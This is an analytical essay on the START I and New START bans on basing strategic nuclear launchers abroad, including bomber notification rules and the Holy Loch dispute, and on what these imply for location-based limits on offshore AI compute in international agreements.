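# Treaty bans on basing strategic launchers abroad, and what they imply for offshore AI compute

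## Strategic launchers, AI compute and limits based on location

Between 1972 and 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed a series of agreements on their long-range nuclear weapons. One of these, START I, banned each side from basing such weapons outside its national territory. An earlier agreement, SALT II, had only narrower clauses that tended to limit such basing, not a general ban.

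Some researchers want governments to limit AI by limiting compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centers that hold them. Such an agreement might treat compute differently depending on where it is located, and would then have to address the data centers that firms build and rent abroad, including in the Gulf states. The missile treaties are a precedent, because two rivals agreed on where each could keep the launchers they had agreed to limit.

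### The weapons and the unit of account

The treaties covered three main kinds of weapon, together called strategic offensive arms. The first is the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile that is boosted by rockets onto a high arc and then coasts most of the way to its target. The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to START I, sets the threshold at a range of more than 5,500 kilometers. The text of SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, gives this as the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union. An ICBM is therefore, roughly, a missile that can reach the other country from home. A missile with half that range falls outside the definition, although it could hit some of the same cities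 from a base in a neighboring country. Soviet negotiators made a similar argument during the SALT II talks, when they proposed to include American "forward-based systems", meaning nuclear aircraft and other arms in or near Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory.

The START I range threshold for a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is only 600 kilometers, presumably because the submarine can carry the missile most of the way. With some exceptions, a heavy bomber is a bomber of a type that can fly more than 8,000 kilometers without refueling or that carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles (pilotless winged weapons with a range above 600 kilometers).

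A launcher is the device that holds a missile, readies it and fires it. It may be a silo in the ground, a road or rail vehicle, or a tube in a submarine. Treaties came to count launchers more than missiles because crews can store a missile in a shed and move it at night, while a silo is a concrete shaft that takes months to dig and stays where it is. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises the US Congress, warned that if a treaty cut only missiles and left the empty silos and submarine tubes, a side could secretly put missiles back into them.

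START I took this logic further, with the parties accepting a less accurate count so that each could check it against what it saw. Under the State Department's *START Treaty* text, every deployed launcher counted as holding one missile, whether or not it did. An ICBM that had been removed from its silo but left at the base still counted as being in the silo. A new silo counted once builders had finished digging and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first.

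Counting launchers left a loophole, since a side with many spare missiles could reload and fire again. SALT II therefore banned the parties from keeping more ICBMs at launch sites than normal deployment required, and from developing systems for rapid reloading.

### Checking the count

At first, each side checked the other from a distance. The treaties call a state's own instruments for doing this, above all satellites, "national technical means of verification". A history of SALT II on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website also mentions intercepting telemetry, the signals a missile transmits during a test flight. In a 1972 speech quoted in The Space Review, CIA director Richard Helms called the photo-reconnaissance satellite "the primary means of verification for SALT". Under SALT II, each side promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately hide things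 from them.

Satellite images make it hard to distinguish objects that look alike, though they work well for counting silos. The American side worried that it could not tell deployments of the Soviet SS-16, an ICBM, from those of the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that appeared to share components with it. According to FAS, the negotiators solved this by banning the SS-16 outright.

START I added on-site inspections to satellite monitoring. Each party declared its weapons and their locations in a shared database and notified the other of changes. Inspectors could then visit declared bases to check the numbers against the database, examine a deployed missile to confirm that it carried no more warheads than declared, and visit suspect sites to look for covert assembly of mobile missiles. Satellites gave some warning of weapons or sites that a party had not declared.

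### The treaties from 1972 to 2026

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements on the same day in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defenses. The Interim Agreement froze offensive launchers at unequal levels. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with ceilings of 710 and 950 submarine launch tubes, respectively. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* lists the agreement's term as five years.

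SALT II replaced the freeze with an equal ceiling of 2,400 launchers, heavy bombers and ballistic missiles carried on aircraft, which was due to fall to 2,250. START I lowered the ceiling to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers on each side and added a limit of 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) gives the last ceilings as 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. Those limits lapsed in February 2026, and no legally binding limits replaced them, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026).

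| Agreement | Signed | In force | Legal status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | Ended after US withdrawal in June 2002 | Arms Control Association |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | Expired | NTI |
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | Never | Never ratified; a political commitment until 1986 | FAS |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | Expired 5 December 2009 | Congressional Research Service |
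| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | Expired 5 February 2026 | Liang |

SALT II needs care as a precedent because it was never ratified. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the vote never took place. International law still obliged both signatories not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until they made clear that they would not join it, and both governments announced that they would observe the terms if the other did. For most of its duration, the treaty depended on these declarations, which either side could withdraw. In May 1986, President Reagan ended the US policy of observing the terms, after accusing the Soviet Union of violations.

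Nothing has replaced New START so far. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement included no steps toward limits on arsenals. START I's basing rule was implemented for fifteen years but therefore no longer binds anyone.

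### Clusters, and who uses them

A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one task. People often give its size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing power.

Clusters do two main jobs, training and inference. In training, software repeatedly feeds a model text or other data, measures its errors and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. In a large training run, thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange partial results, so developers prefer to keep them close together on fast links. The result is a file of weights, which anyone who holds it can copy. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Each request needs few chips and doesn't depend on other requests, so a company can spread inference over many sites.

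Training and inference are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The same chips can usually do either, and a building looks much the same from outside in both cases. In reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, much of the chip time is spent producing the attempts, which is inference. A treaty that restricted training but not inference would need some way to tell them apart.

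The larger difference between missiles and compute clusters is who controls them. Ordinarily, a superpower owned its missiles, its own forces operated them, and its own leaders decided on their use. With a cluster, different parties can easily hold these roles. An AI developer may own both the chips and the building, or place its own chips in a building that another company runs. It may also use cloud rental, buying computing time from a provider by the hour or under a contract of several years, without handling the hardware.

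Rented compute can be used over a network from anywhere with a good connection. The renter's engineers log in from their own offices, send code and data to the cluster, start the job and copy the results back. No hardware crosses a border for customs to inspect. A firm can train a model on another continent without employing anyone there. Its home state, where it has its headquarters, may have no routine way to observe the job. The host state, where the cluster is located, can see a large building that uses a lot of electricity, but may know little about what runs inside.

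Offshore compute is compute that a firm owns, operates or rents outside its home state. A firm that builds its own data center abroad has staff, property and permits there, while one that rents may have only a contract and a password.

### Why limit compute, and why by location

International limits on AI pose a problem that missile negotiators would have recognized, because a dangerous model is a file that no satellite can photograph. Chips, however, are physical, expensive and hard to make. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and observe that such agreements rely largely on controlling hardware. A common tool is the compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible and below which the parties leave users alone. Negotiators can set it as a total number of calculations,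 which suits a single training run, or as calculations per second, which suits a facility.

This looks workable for two reasons. First, very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Second, large sites are easy to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

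Detection may fail below that size, and they expect enforcement to break down there first. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, the threshold has to fall, and inspectors must look for smaller rooms in more ordinary buildings. Limits on training clusters also have a weakness that limits on launchers did not. A missile needs its launcher at the moment of use, but once a model is trained, a copy can run on far fewer chips somewhere else.

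A location limit allows, bans or caps compute according to where it is. Compute can also be limited in other ways. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let large data centers stay where they are, under private ownership, provided that the parties monitor them. Adding location limits can make cheating easier to recognize. START I relied heavily on them, at home as well as abroad. It allowed deployed silos only at ICBM bases. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in restricted areas of at most five square kilometers each, though they could leave for limited purposes. Missiles outside launchers could be only at listed types of facility or in transit for up to 30 days. An analyst who spotted a missile anywhere else could tell that something was wrong without counting the whole arsenal.

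Applying the same approach to compute requires establishing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors can visit data centers and count the chips, or the chips can report a rough position. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research group, that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78 percent, to the company that owns them, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent. The comparison somewhat understates how many chips can be located, because the search for buildings covered only large sites and used public sources. Governments with inspectors and sales records could surely do better. Still, it is currently easier to learn who owns a chip than where it is, which is a problem for a rule based on location.

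Suppose two states agree to cap the compute on their own territory, and a firm from one of them then rents 50,000 chips in a third state that never signed the agreement. Read literally, the cap does not cover that cluster. The parties could instead cap all compute that their firms use, wherever it is located. The home state would then be making a promise about machines in a country where it has no police or inspectors, and those machines may belong to a local company with other customers. So the parties have to decide whether their limit covers clusters abroad and, if it does, which state answers for a breach: the host state, the home state of the firm that owns or operates the cluster, or the home state of the firm that rents it.

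## What SALT II, START I and related treaties say about basing abroad

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed not to base a weapon limited by treaty abroad in 1972, when they applied the rule to missile defenses. They extended it to strategic offensive arms only in 1991, with START I, and New START applied it from 2011 until February 2026.

### Missile defenses in 1972

The ABM Treaty limited interceptor missiles, their launchers and the radars that guide them. In Article IX, each party promised "not to transfer to other States, and not to deploy outside its national territory" any such system or component.

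Article IX looks almost redundant as a rule on deployment, because Article III already prohibited ABM components everywhere except in two areas, each with a radius of 150 kilometers. One area had to be centered on the party's capital and the other had to contain ICBM silos. The parties later cut this to one area each. Article IX probably added a little. A circle of that size around a missile field near a border could reach into the neighboring country, and Article IX kept the interceptors on the home side. It also meant that a party could not justify deploying abroad by arguing that Article III applied only to its own territory.

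Article V also banned ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile land vehicles, so a party could not get around the territorial rule by using places that belong to no state. Article VI allowed the parties to build new early-warning radars only along the edges of their own territory, facing outward. The commentary published with the treaty explains that radars in those positions would not contribute to an effective defense of the interior. The rule did not apply to existing radars elsewhere. Article VIII required a party to destroy or dismantle any components it had put outside the permitted areas, under procedures that the two sides would agree on.

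Article IX of the ABM Treaty has no exception for visits or short stays. The negotiators didn't need one because interceptor sites don't move. The same rule was harder to write for offensive arms because submarines and bombers routinely travel.

### SALT II and its narrower clauses

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* contains no general ban on basing those arms abroad. The phrase "national territory" occurs only in Article XVI, on advance notice of missile launches. Each party had to announce its planned ICBM launches, except for single launches from test ranges or deployment areas where the missile would stay within the party's own borders. The negotiators therefore used the ABM Treaty's phrase for launch notices rather than for a general ban on basing abroad.

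The SALT II ceiling applied to launchers wherever they were. Article VI applied the limits to arms in service, in the final stage of construction, in storage or under repair, and did not mention location. A heavy bomber at a foreign airfield would have counted toward the limit of 2,400, as would one at home. A compute treaty on this model would count a state's clusters abroad toward its cap without banning them.

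Whether a party could keep a particular weapon abroad depended on more specific clauses, some of them in a short-term supplement called the Protocol. The table shows what the rules would have been if both the treaty and the Protocol had entered into force.

| Weapon | Relevant clause | Could a party keep it abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Silos and other fixed ICBM launchers | Article IV: no new ones, no moving the old ones | No |
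| Mobile ICBM launchers | Protocol: no deployment through 1981; Article IX: none for heavy ICBMs at any time | Not through 1981; after that, only for light ICBMs |
| Missile submarines | Article III: launch tubes count toward the ceiling | Yes |
| Heavy bombers | Article III: bombers count toward the ceiling | Yes |
| Ballistic missiles with a range above 600 km on surface ships | Article IX: banned | No, and not in home waters either |
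| Ballistic or cruise missile launchers on the seabed or on lake and river beds | Article IX: banned | No, and not in home waters either |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Article IX: banned | No |
| Cruise missiles with a range above 600 km on land-based or sea-based launchers | Protocol: no deployment through 1981 | Not through 1981; yes after that |

Article IV of SALT II did the most to keep launchers at home, although its purpose was presumably to limit the number of silos and keep them easy to count. Neither side had ICBM silos on foreign soil in 1979, and the article barred both from building new silos or relocating existing ones, so neither could put any on an ally's territory. Paragraph 8 also prohibited converting launchers of shorter-range land-based missiles into ICBM launchers, so a medium-range launcher in an allied country could not later become an intercontinental one.

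The bans in Article IX applied to certain ways of carrying a weapon, whether at home or abroad. In the signed text of SALT II (1979), the seabed ban explicitly covered the whole ocean floor, including the zone close to shore. START I later repeated the clause. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the US government's commentary on START I, explains that the clause went further than a multilateral treaty of 1971, which banned nuclear weapons on the seabed only beyond a coastal zone 12 miles wide. The clause also covered a party's own coastal and inland waters, such as Lake Baikal in the Soviet Union, and banned production and testing.

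The surface-ship ban came with an understanding that the parties could keep transporting ballistic missiles as they already did. The orbital ban was aimed at the Soviet Union's fractional orbital missiles, which enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit of the Earth. The Soviet Union had eighteen launchers for these missiles at its Tyura-Tam test range. Under the agreed understandings, it would have had to dismantle or destroy twelve of them and could have converted the other six to test modernized missiles.

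The Protocol has no clause on location, but its ban on deploying long-range cruise missiles on land-based or sea-based launchers would have kept such American missiles out of Western Europe for a time, because it applied everywhere. The parties could still develop these missiles, and could flight-test them as long as they did not carry multiple independently targetable warheads. The ban would have ended with the Protocol on 31 December 1981, and the Protocol could take effect only together with the treaty, which never entered into force. Article XII of the treaty contained a general promise not to circumvent its terms through other states, but it did not set a rule on where a party may base its own launchers.

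### The dispute over forward-based systems

During the SALT II talks, Soviet negotiators tried to restrict American forward-based systems, meaning weapons stationed abroad, but not the long-range launchers that the treaty was going to count. *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, a top-secret American paper now held by the Ford presidential library, reproduces the draft treaty as of 13 November 1975, with each side's proposals in brackets. None of the draft's twenty articles deals with basing strategic launchers abroad.

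The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, raised the subject twice in August 1975. In connection with the draft article on circumvention, he asked the United States to declare that it would stop building up the nuclear systems that could reach the Soviet Union because of their "geographical deployment", and would take steps to reduce them.

On 29 August Semenov raised the issue again, in what looks like an offer of a trade. The American draft gave 1977 as the latest date for starting the next round of talks, and the Soviet draft gave 1980 or 1981. Semenov accepted 1977, but added that the Soviet side would use those talks to raise forward-based systems and the existence of nuclear weapons in third countries.

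The Americans accepted the date but not the agenda. On 10 and 11 September they presented new wording that fitted the Soviet proposal but omitted forward-based systems. Their chief negotiator, Ambassador Johnson, stated that the United States did not agree to include either subject in the terms of reference. Article XIV of the treaty that the two presidents signed four years later follows the American position. It commits both sides to further negotiations on strategic arms without mentioning either subject.

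The two governments disagreed about what makes a weapon strategic. The Soviet side judged by position, since an aircraft that can bomb Soviet cities from a nearby airfield does much the same job as a missile in North Dakota. The American side preferred to judge by the weapon's type and range, regardless of where it was based.

Counting weapons by type misses the added danger when one is moved closer to its target. Counting them by position gives a total that changes whenever an aircraft carrier sails into or out of range, and it involves allies who host the weapons but do not take part in the talks. In negotiations over compute, a count by type would miss less than it did with aircraft, because a chip's performance does not depend on which country it is in.

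The draft also shows an early stage of the dispute over cruise missiles at sea. The Soviet side proposed to ban those with ranges above 600 kilometers. The American paper proposes deleting that ban and leaving cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range without limits for the time being. Both gaps remained when the two countries signed START I sixteen years later.

### START I, Article V, paragraph 28

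START I dropped SALT II's freeze on silos, which had indirectly kept silos on each party's own territory. A party could now build new silos at its ICBM bases as long as it stayed within the overall limits, except silos for heavy ICBMs, which only the Soviet Union had. Paragraph 28 of Article V banned basing abroad directly and extended the ban to submarines and bombers, which SALT II had not barred from being based abroad.

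START I bans basing abroad in a one-sentence paragraph, in which each party "undertakes not to base strategic offensive arms subject to the limitations of this ...". The ban therefore covers only basing, only arms that the treaty limits, and only places outside the party's national territory.

"Base" is a weaker verb than "locate", which the negotiators tended to use when they wanted to keep a weapon out of a place altogether. Paragraph 8 of the same article uses "locate" to restrict deployed silos to ICBM bases. Paragraph 27 barred a party from locating strategic arms at facilities it had declared closed, so the drafters had to add exceptions for arms passing through and for visiting bombers. If "base" means to give a weapon a regular home, a ban on basing allows visits without any such exception.

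In Article IV, the parties agreed to base test bombers only at flight test centers and production plants. The American commentary interprets this as a restriction on permanent basing that does not rule out visits elsewhere. The parties made this distinction explicit for paragraph 28 by attaching an agreed statement that allowed submarines to call at foreign ports and bombers to stay abroad temporarily. They could still disagree about a particular case, since American missile submarines had operated from Holy Loch in Scotland for almost thirty years and Washington did not regard this as basing.

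The ban in paragraph 28 applied only to arms "subject to the limitations" of the treaty. The negotiators never agreed on a definition of "strategic offensive arms". Instead, they listed the weapons the treaty would limit and defined each category to include modernized replacements. The US State Department's copy of the treaty names six American and twelve Soviet types of ballistic missile. The lists also covered heavy bombers and the long-range nuclear cruise missiles they carried.

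The treaty covered the listed weapons broadly. An ICBM came under it when the missile first left the factory, a submarine's launch tubes when the submarine was first launched, and a bomber when its airframe first left the assembly building. According to the American commentary, an ICBM with a conventional warhead was still an ICBM, so a party could not have based one abroad by replacing its nuclear warhead.

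If one side developed a new kind of strategic arm and the two sides disagreed about whether the treaty covered it, they had to discuss the question in a joint commission. The side with the new weapon had to try to resolve the dispute, but it did not have to delay deployment, so it could have stationed the weapon in a third country while the talks continued. The two governments had already disagreed about non-nuclear systems. The United States held that a future non-nuclear system could not be a new kind of strategic offensive arm, and the Soviet Union did not accept that.

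"National territory" also needed explaining, though it seems the simplest of the three expressions. The American commentary includes the fifty states, the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Virgin Islands. The list is based on sovereignty, so START I treated a bomber on Guam as based within national territory, even though Guam is far closer to Asia than to the American mainland. A bomber at an airfield in Canada would have counted as based abroad. The list also excludes American military bases on another state's soil, whatever rights the United States had there. For the Soviet Union, the phrase stopped working as intended within months of the signing, when the country broke up and left strategic weapons in several successor states.

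National territory also excludes the high seas, outer space and other places that belong to no state. The ban on basing abroad would be awkward to apply there, because a submarine on patrol is outside national territory but still has a home port. For these places, START I instead kept most of SALT II's bans on particular platforms. Paragraph 18 of Article V prohibited ballistic missiles on surface ships, launchers on the seabed and nuclear weapons in orbit, and added a ban on free-floating launchers.

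### Weapons outside the ban

The forward-based aircraft of the 1975 dispute were the largest omission. According to the American commentary, the Soviet Union again proposed during the START negotiations to treat these aircraft, such as those based in Europe and on aircraft carriers, as strategic offensive arms. The United States again refused, and the parties agreed to leave such systems unconstrained. The United States could therefore permanently base fighter-bombers with nuclear bombs in Germany or Britain without breaching paragraph 28.

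Some land-based intermediate-range missiles could also have struck the other side from an ally's territory, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had already eliminated them by 1991.

Sea-launched cruise missiles were not on the lists either, and START I placed no limit on them. The two governments exchanged declarations about their planned deployments of the long-range nuclear versions on 31 July 1991, the day they signed the treaty. These declarations were politically binding, so breaking one would damage relations but would not violate international law. START I did not prohibit a ship carrying such missiles from having its home port in a foreign country.

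Some Soviet weapons were exempt too. The treaty did not list the Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called Backfire, as a heavy bomber, on the basis of a separate Soviet declaration. The treaty's basing ban therefore did not apply to it.

The negotiators showed that they could attach a basing rule to a weapon without counting it. The Soviet Union had 37 naval airplanes, known in the West as Bear D, built on the airframe of a heavy bomber. The parties agreed not to count them, and in return the Soviet Union gave legally binding letters that assured the other side the airplanes carried equipment only for maritime operations and restricted where it could base them. The parties could have used the same method for forward-based aircraft or cruise missiles if both had wanted to.

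Paragraph 28 applied to the weapons that least needed foreign bases. An ICBM can by definition reach the other country from home, and roughly speaking a heavy bomber can too. Shorter-range aircraft need bases close to their targets, and paragraph 28 did not prohibit those bases. By 1991 the Soviet Union had a treaty rule on foreign basing, but that rule did not cover the American weapons that Semenov had complained about in 1975.

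A compute treaty that banned only clusters above a certain size from being kept abroad could leave a similar gap. A firm could keep many smaller clusters in the same foreign country, and whether that mattered would depend on how well it could make them work together.

### New START, Article IV, paragraph 11

New START kept the ban in slightly different words, providing that strategic offensive arms subject to the treaty "shall not be based outside the national territory of each Party". The main changes were in the exceptions, which START I had put in a separate agreed statement and New START included in the same paragraph. They covered submarine passage and aircraft flights under international law, submarine visits to ports of third states, and temporary stays by heavy bombers. The paragraph also required a party to notify the other when it temporarily located heavy bombers abroad.

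The negotiators also moved the rule from a long list of prohibited activities in START I to a New START article on where each kind of weapon may be. The article's earlier paragraphs let the parties base deployed ICBM launchers only at ICBM bases and deployed heavy bombers only at air bases, and install deployed submarine launchers only on ballistic missile submarines. The last paragraph, paragraph 11, contains the rule restricting the country in which the weapons may be based.

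New START covered fewer weapons in some respects. Its articles do not repeat START I's express bans on seabed launchers and orbital weapons. A party could also remove a whole type of heavy bomber from the treaty by converting or eliminating every nuclear-equipped bomber of that type. The basing rule would then no longer apply to the converted aircraft, so their owner could station them abroad permanently. Each party had the right to raise new kinds of strategic arms in a bilateral commission, but again the other party did not have to wait.

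Neither paragraph was binding during the fourteen months between START I's expiry and New START's entry into force. New START had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of at most five years, which the parties used in full. It ended in February 2026, and extending it again would have required a further agreement.

### The position since February 2026

No treaty between the United States and Russia has restricted the basing of strategic arms abroad since New START expired. Soon after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of the Arms Control Wonk podcast, discussed a reported "handshake deal" under which the two sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a successor. Such an informal promise is hard to enforce, and it is unclear whether stationing a bomber or a missile in a third country would have counted as drastic.

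The six months ended without a new agreement. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (August 2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits temporarily, but Washington was not interested because it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in further proposals.

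In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and said he expected them to take a long time once they started (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

Statements in November were friendlier but set no limits, including on where a government may keep its missiles. RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, reported that the American ambassador to NATO thought a new treaty possible, with all nuclear powers taking part. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), from another Russian state outlet, reported that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought when they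 announced their dialogue on nuclear risks at a summit in Shenzhen.

No treaty between the United States and Russia now stops either country from basing heavy bombers, missile submarines or even ICBMs in a third state that agrees to host them. Outside any state's territory, older multilateral treaties still bar their parties from placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed beyond the 12-mile coastal zone.

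## Port visits, temporary bomber deployments and Holy Loch

START I's ban on basing abroad left open what a submarine or bomber could do in another country without being based there. The two governments answered most of this question in the Eighth Agreed Statement, a legally binding part of the treaty. The hardest case, an American submarine operation in Scotland, was covered in separate letters that were not legally binding.

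### Basing and presence

The Eighth Agreed Statement (in *Agreed Statements*) first tightened the ban by allowing each party to base its strategic offensive arms only within its national territory, at permanent bases that the treaty specified and that were equipped to support such arms over the long term.

A base on national territory was not automatically subject to listing and inspection. Guam is US territory, but the parties left Andersen Air Force Base there off the list of bomber bases because no heavy bombers were permanently based at it in 1991. If the United States later based heavy bombers there permanently, it would have to list the base and admit Soviet inspectors. Temporary visits by bombers did not trigger this requirement.

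Under the statement, the ban did not affect the parties' rights under international law to send submarines through foreign waters, fly aircraft abroad or make submarine visits to the ports of third states. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the US government's commentary, these port visits included those by ballistic missile submarines. The statement set no maximum length for port visits and did not require the parties to report them.

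A White House fact sheet on START called the rule a ban on "permanent basing". Paragraph 28 does not contain the word "permanent", but the phrase fairly summarizes the paragraph and the agreed statement together.

### Bombers abroad

The parties could also station heavy bombers abroad temporarily, for purposes "not inconsistent with the Treaty". The American commentary gives conventional military operations against a third state as an example. If a party's bombers were going to stay abroad for more than 30 days, it had to notify the other party before the 30 days ended. If it had more than 30 bombers abroad at once, it had to give notice within 48 hours.

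Suppose the United States planned to send 12 bombers to an airfield in Britain for 40 days. That is well below the threshold for the number of bombers, so it would not have to notify Moscow when they arrived. Because the stay would exceed 30 days, it would have to notify Moscow by the end of day 30, but it could wait until then even though it had planned the longer stay from the start.

If the United States sent 31 bombers abroad for a week, it would have to notify Moscow within 48 hours, because the number would exceed the threshold even though the stay would be well short of 30 days. The statement does not specify when the 48 hours begin. The natural reading is that they begin when the thirty-first bomber is abroad, so the deadline would fall about five days before the deployment ended. Sending 16 of the bombers to Britain and 15 to Spain would make no difference, because the threshold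 applied to the total outside national territory.

Thirty bombers could stay abroad for exactly 30 days without any notice. Under the American commentary, only continuous days count, so a party could presumably bring its bombers home on day 29 and send them out again with a new 30-day allowance. Neither the statement nor the commentary specifies how long the aircraft had to stay home. It is also unclear whether a party could restart the count by replacing the aircraft one at a time while the deployment continued.

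These thresholds showed the other side when it might want to ask questions, but they did not limit how many bombers a party could send or how long the bombers could stay. A party that had given notice could leave its bombers in place as long as the stationing was still temporary and its purpose was consistent with the treaty. A deployment that a government kept extending would at some point have become basing, but the parties never agreed on how many days that would take.

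### Raising a concern

If either party had concerns about these rules, both had to discuss them and, if necessary, provide information to resolve them. They could do this through diplomats or in the treaty's joint commission.

The Soviet Union had pressed for some right to inspect American forces abroad, but the United States refused to put one in the treaty. As a compromise, the parties agreed that they did "not rule out" inspections or visits in certain cases. According to the American commentary, these could include visits to places outside national territory, but the treaty gave neither party a right to them. A government that suspected a hidden base in a third country could therefore insist on discussing its concerns, but could not demand to visit the site.

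START I gave each party some indirect ways to check on the other's bombers. Up to seven times a year, each could ask the other to display mobile missile launchers or bombers in the open, where satellites could see them. A request about bombers covered one air base, and the display had to begin within 12 hours. The display could show that many bombers were away from their home base, but not where they were.

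### Bombers after a crisis

START I had separate rules for an "operational dispersal", in which a party spread out its missiles, submarines and bombers so that an attack could not destroy them all. Article XIV did not limit how often a party could disperse its forces, for how long or with how many weapons. The parties restricted dispersals to times of crisis in the Seventh Agreed Statement and said they expected them to be rare.

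During a dispersal, each side could refuse inspections and suspend most notifications under the treaty's Notification Protocol. The Eighth Agreed Statement separately required notice of bombers abroad, given through diplomatic channels, so on a literal reading that requirement still applied. A government that had dispersed its bombers because it feared an attack would have had a strong reason to argue that it did not.

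The dispersing party decided when the dispersal was over, but under paragraph 4(c) of Article XIV, all its heavy bombers first had to be back within national territory and to have resumed normal operations, a term the parties did not define. If some bombers needed to stay abroad for a purpose consistent with the treaty, the parties had to begin diplomatic consultations immediately so that the dispersing party could give suitable assurances.

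This was stricter than the ordinary rule. In normal times, a dozen bombers could spend four weeks in Europe without notification, but after a dispersal, even a few bombers still abroad would require immediate talks. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the parties included the provision to reassure the Soviet Union that bombers would not remain close to its territory. The negotiators adjusted the rule because the same aircraft at the same airfield could look more threatening after a crisis than during a routine exercise.

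### Changes in New START

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the American government's commentary on the later treaty, explains the difference between basing and presence more fully. Basing required a permanent facility that supported a weapon's long-term operation. For an ICBM or heavy bomber, the facility had to support routine day-to-day operations. The treaty database also assigned each weapon to a particular facility, and a bomber visiting another airfield was temporarily "located" there but still "based" at its assigned home.

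New START's paragraph on basing abroad omits both of START I's thresholds for bombers and leaves the details of notice to its protocol. Under START I, notice of bombers abroad went through diplomats. New START's notifications normally went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two government offices that routinely exchanged treaty data, so a notice about bombers would have attracted less attention and been less likely to look like a diplomatic incident.

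The duty to clear up doubts also changed. Under START I, a concern on either side was enough to require discussion. Article VIII of New START required a party to act, for example by providing information in advance, only when that party decided that its own conduct might create an ambiguous situation. The other party could still raise its concerns in the treaty's consultative commission.

The distinction between "based" and "located" may also have left a gap for mobile missiles. According to the commentary, New START did not restrict where deployed mobile ICBM launchers could be located, because missiles that are hard to find and destroy were considered stabilizing. Read literally, the treaty would have let Russia send a mobile launcher to Belarus on a field exercise, since the launcher would be located there but still based in Russia. The parties probably did not intend this, because they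 wrote exceptions for submarines and bombers but none for mobile missiles. START I left less room for this reading, because in peacetime it allowed a road-mobile launcher to leave its deployment area only to move to another declared facility.

### Holy Loch

American missile submarines operated from Holy Loch, a sea inlet in western Scotland, for almost thirty years. Support ships called tenders supplied and repaired them there, so the submarines did not have to cross the Atlantic between patrols.

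The two governments disagreed about whether this was basing. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of Certain Correspondence Related to the Treaty* explains that the United States argued the submarines had their permanent bases in the United States, even though they operated from Scotland for extended periods. The Soviet Union regarded those operations as basing.

A British minister called Holy Loch a base. In Parliament, the MP Paddy Ashdown asked whether the Americans gave notice and sought approval each time a nuclear-powered submarine berthed there (Hansard, 1986). The minister, John Stanley, replied only that confidential agreements between the two governments covered the use of "the base at the Holy Loch". He said this five years before the parties signed START I, so it doesn't settle the legal question, but it suggests that the Soviet description was a natural one.

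The treaty's wording could have supported either side. The long-term support at Holy Loch made it look like a base. But the Eighth Agreed Statement protected port visits without limiting their length, so the Americans could have described thirty years of operations as a long series of visits. START I's rule on tenders would not have closed the site either. Paragraph 29 of Article V prohibited ships formerly declared as missile tenders from carrying, storing or loading submarine missiles, and from tying up to a missile submarine to support it within five kilometers of a submarine base. They could still support submarines elsewhere if they did not handle the missiles.

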